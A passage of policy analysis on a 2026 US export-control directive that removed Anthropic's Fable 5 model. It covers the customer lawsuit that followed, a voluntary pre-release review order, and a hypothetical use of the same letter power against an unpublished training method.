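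According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and the emergency economic powers law. It also claimed that the model and its answers were informational materials, which the emergency powers law exempts. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he was suing because the government might do the same to OpenAI next.

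The controls ended a week later. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims. Legion had regained access to its model and had little reason to continue the suit. No judge decided whether access to a model is an export, so the next Commerce Secretary could still use that theory. The government avoided a final ruling in the encryption cases in much the same way.

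### Voluntary review and the threat behind it

Ten days before the directive, the White House had taken a much gentler approach. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, mainly for dangerous cyber abilities. Officials were to develop tests to decide which models the order would cover. The order expressly does not require developers to obtain a licence or permit.

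Critics soon called it licensing anyway. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that a company now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. The order contains no such requirement, so the argument depends on what the government could do to a company that released a model against its wishes. After 12 June every developer knew that the Commerce Department could remove its product in an afternoon.

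OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later fits this reading. It showed the government its new model, GPT-5.6, and then, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step towards a wider release. It had no legal duty to agree and may have thought the request sensible, but it had also seen what happened to Anthropic.

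A company can take part in a government review and still receive a letter restricting its model. CEPA, a think tank, points out that the Commerce Department had Fable 5 shut down within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, even though the American and British governments had both examined the model before its release. A formal licence would at least have specified what Anthropic was allowed to do. Another critic, in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, called export control the government's fastest and least accountable instrument.

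Supporters of the voluntary approach can reply that it lets most models reach the public quickly and a mandatory system would be slower for everyone. The government also needs some way to act when a danger appears after release, whatever it found beforehand. Anthropic accepts that need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that same month for Congress to pass a law letting the government block unsafe models, with outside assessments and protection against political favouritism.

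The review is hard to judge because the White House has kept its details confidential. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, more than four months after the executive order. It was unclear which models it covered, who had been allowed to read it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. A developer could therefore be subject to a standard it had not been allowed to read.

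### A letter about a training method

The directive did not stop anyone from publishing papers, and Anthropic's American staff could continue capabilities research, including on the two models. To see how the government might use the same instrument against research, suppose Lutnick had written to the San Francisco engineer's employer about her cheaper way of training models.

He wouldn't have needed to put the method on a control list first. The military intelligence provision covers any item subject to the EAR, so it could apply to an unpublished method in the residual EAR99 class. This is an advantage for supporters of legal secrecy, because a letter can cover a discovery that nobody foresaw. But officials would still have to learn about the method. They learned of Fable 5's flaw because the model was on sale and Amazon tested it, whereas a method inside a laboratory has no outside testers.

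The company that received the letter would have had to exclude its foreign engineers from every conversation about the method, starting that evening. A rival laboratory with the same method could have kept discussing it freely, because the letter would have bound only its recipient.

The company could also have ended the licence requirement by publishing the method. To prevent this, Lutnick would have had to forbid publication, and the government would have faced the legal presumption against prior restraint. A control on a product largely avoids that presumption.

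Anthropic had strong reasons to give in quickly, because every day of the dispute cost it revenue and it needed the department's goodwill to get its product back. A professor with a finished paper has no product for the government to shut down. She might obey out of fear, as many speakers in San Diego did in 1982, or she might post the paper before a letter arrived, when it would be too late to prevent publication.

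Compliance would also be harder to check. Anyone with a Claude account could see on the night of 12 June that Fable 5 was no longer available, but nobody outside the building would have known if the engineer had explained her method to a colleague on a work visa the next morning.
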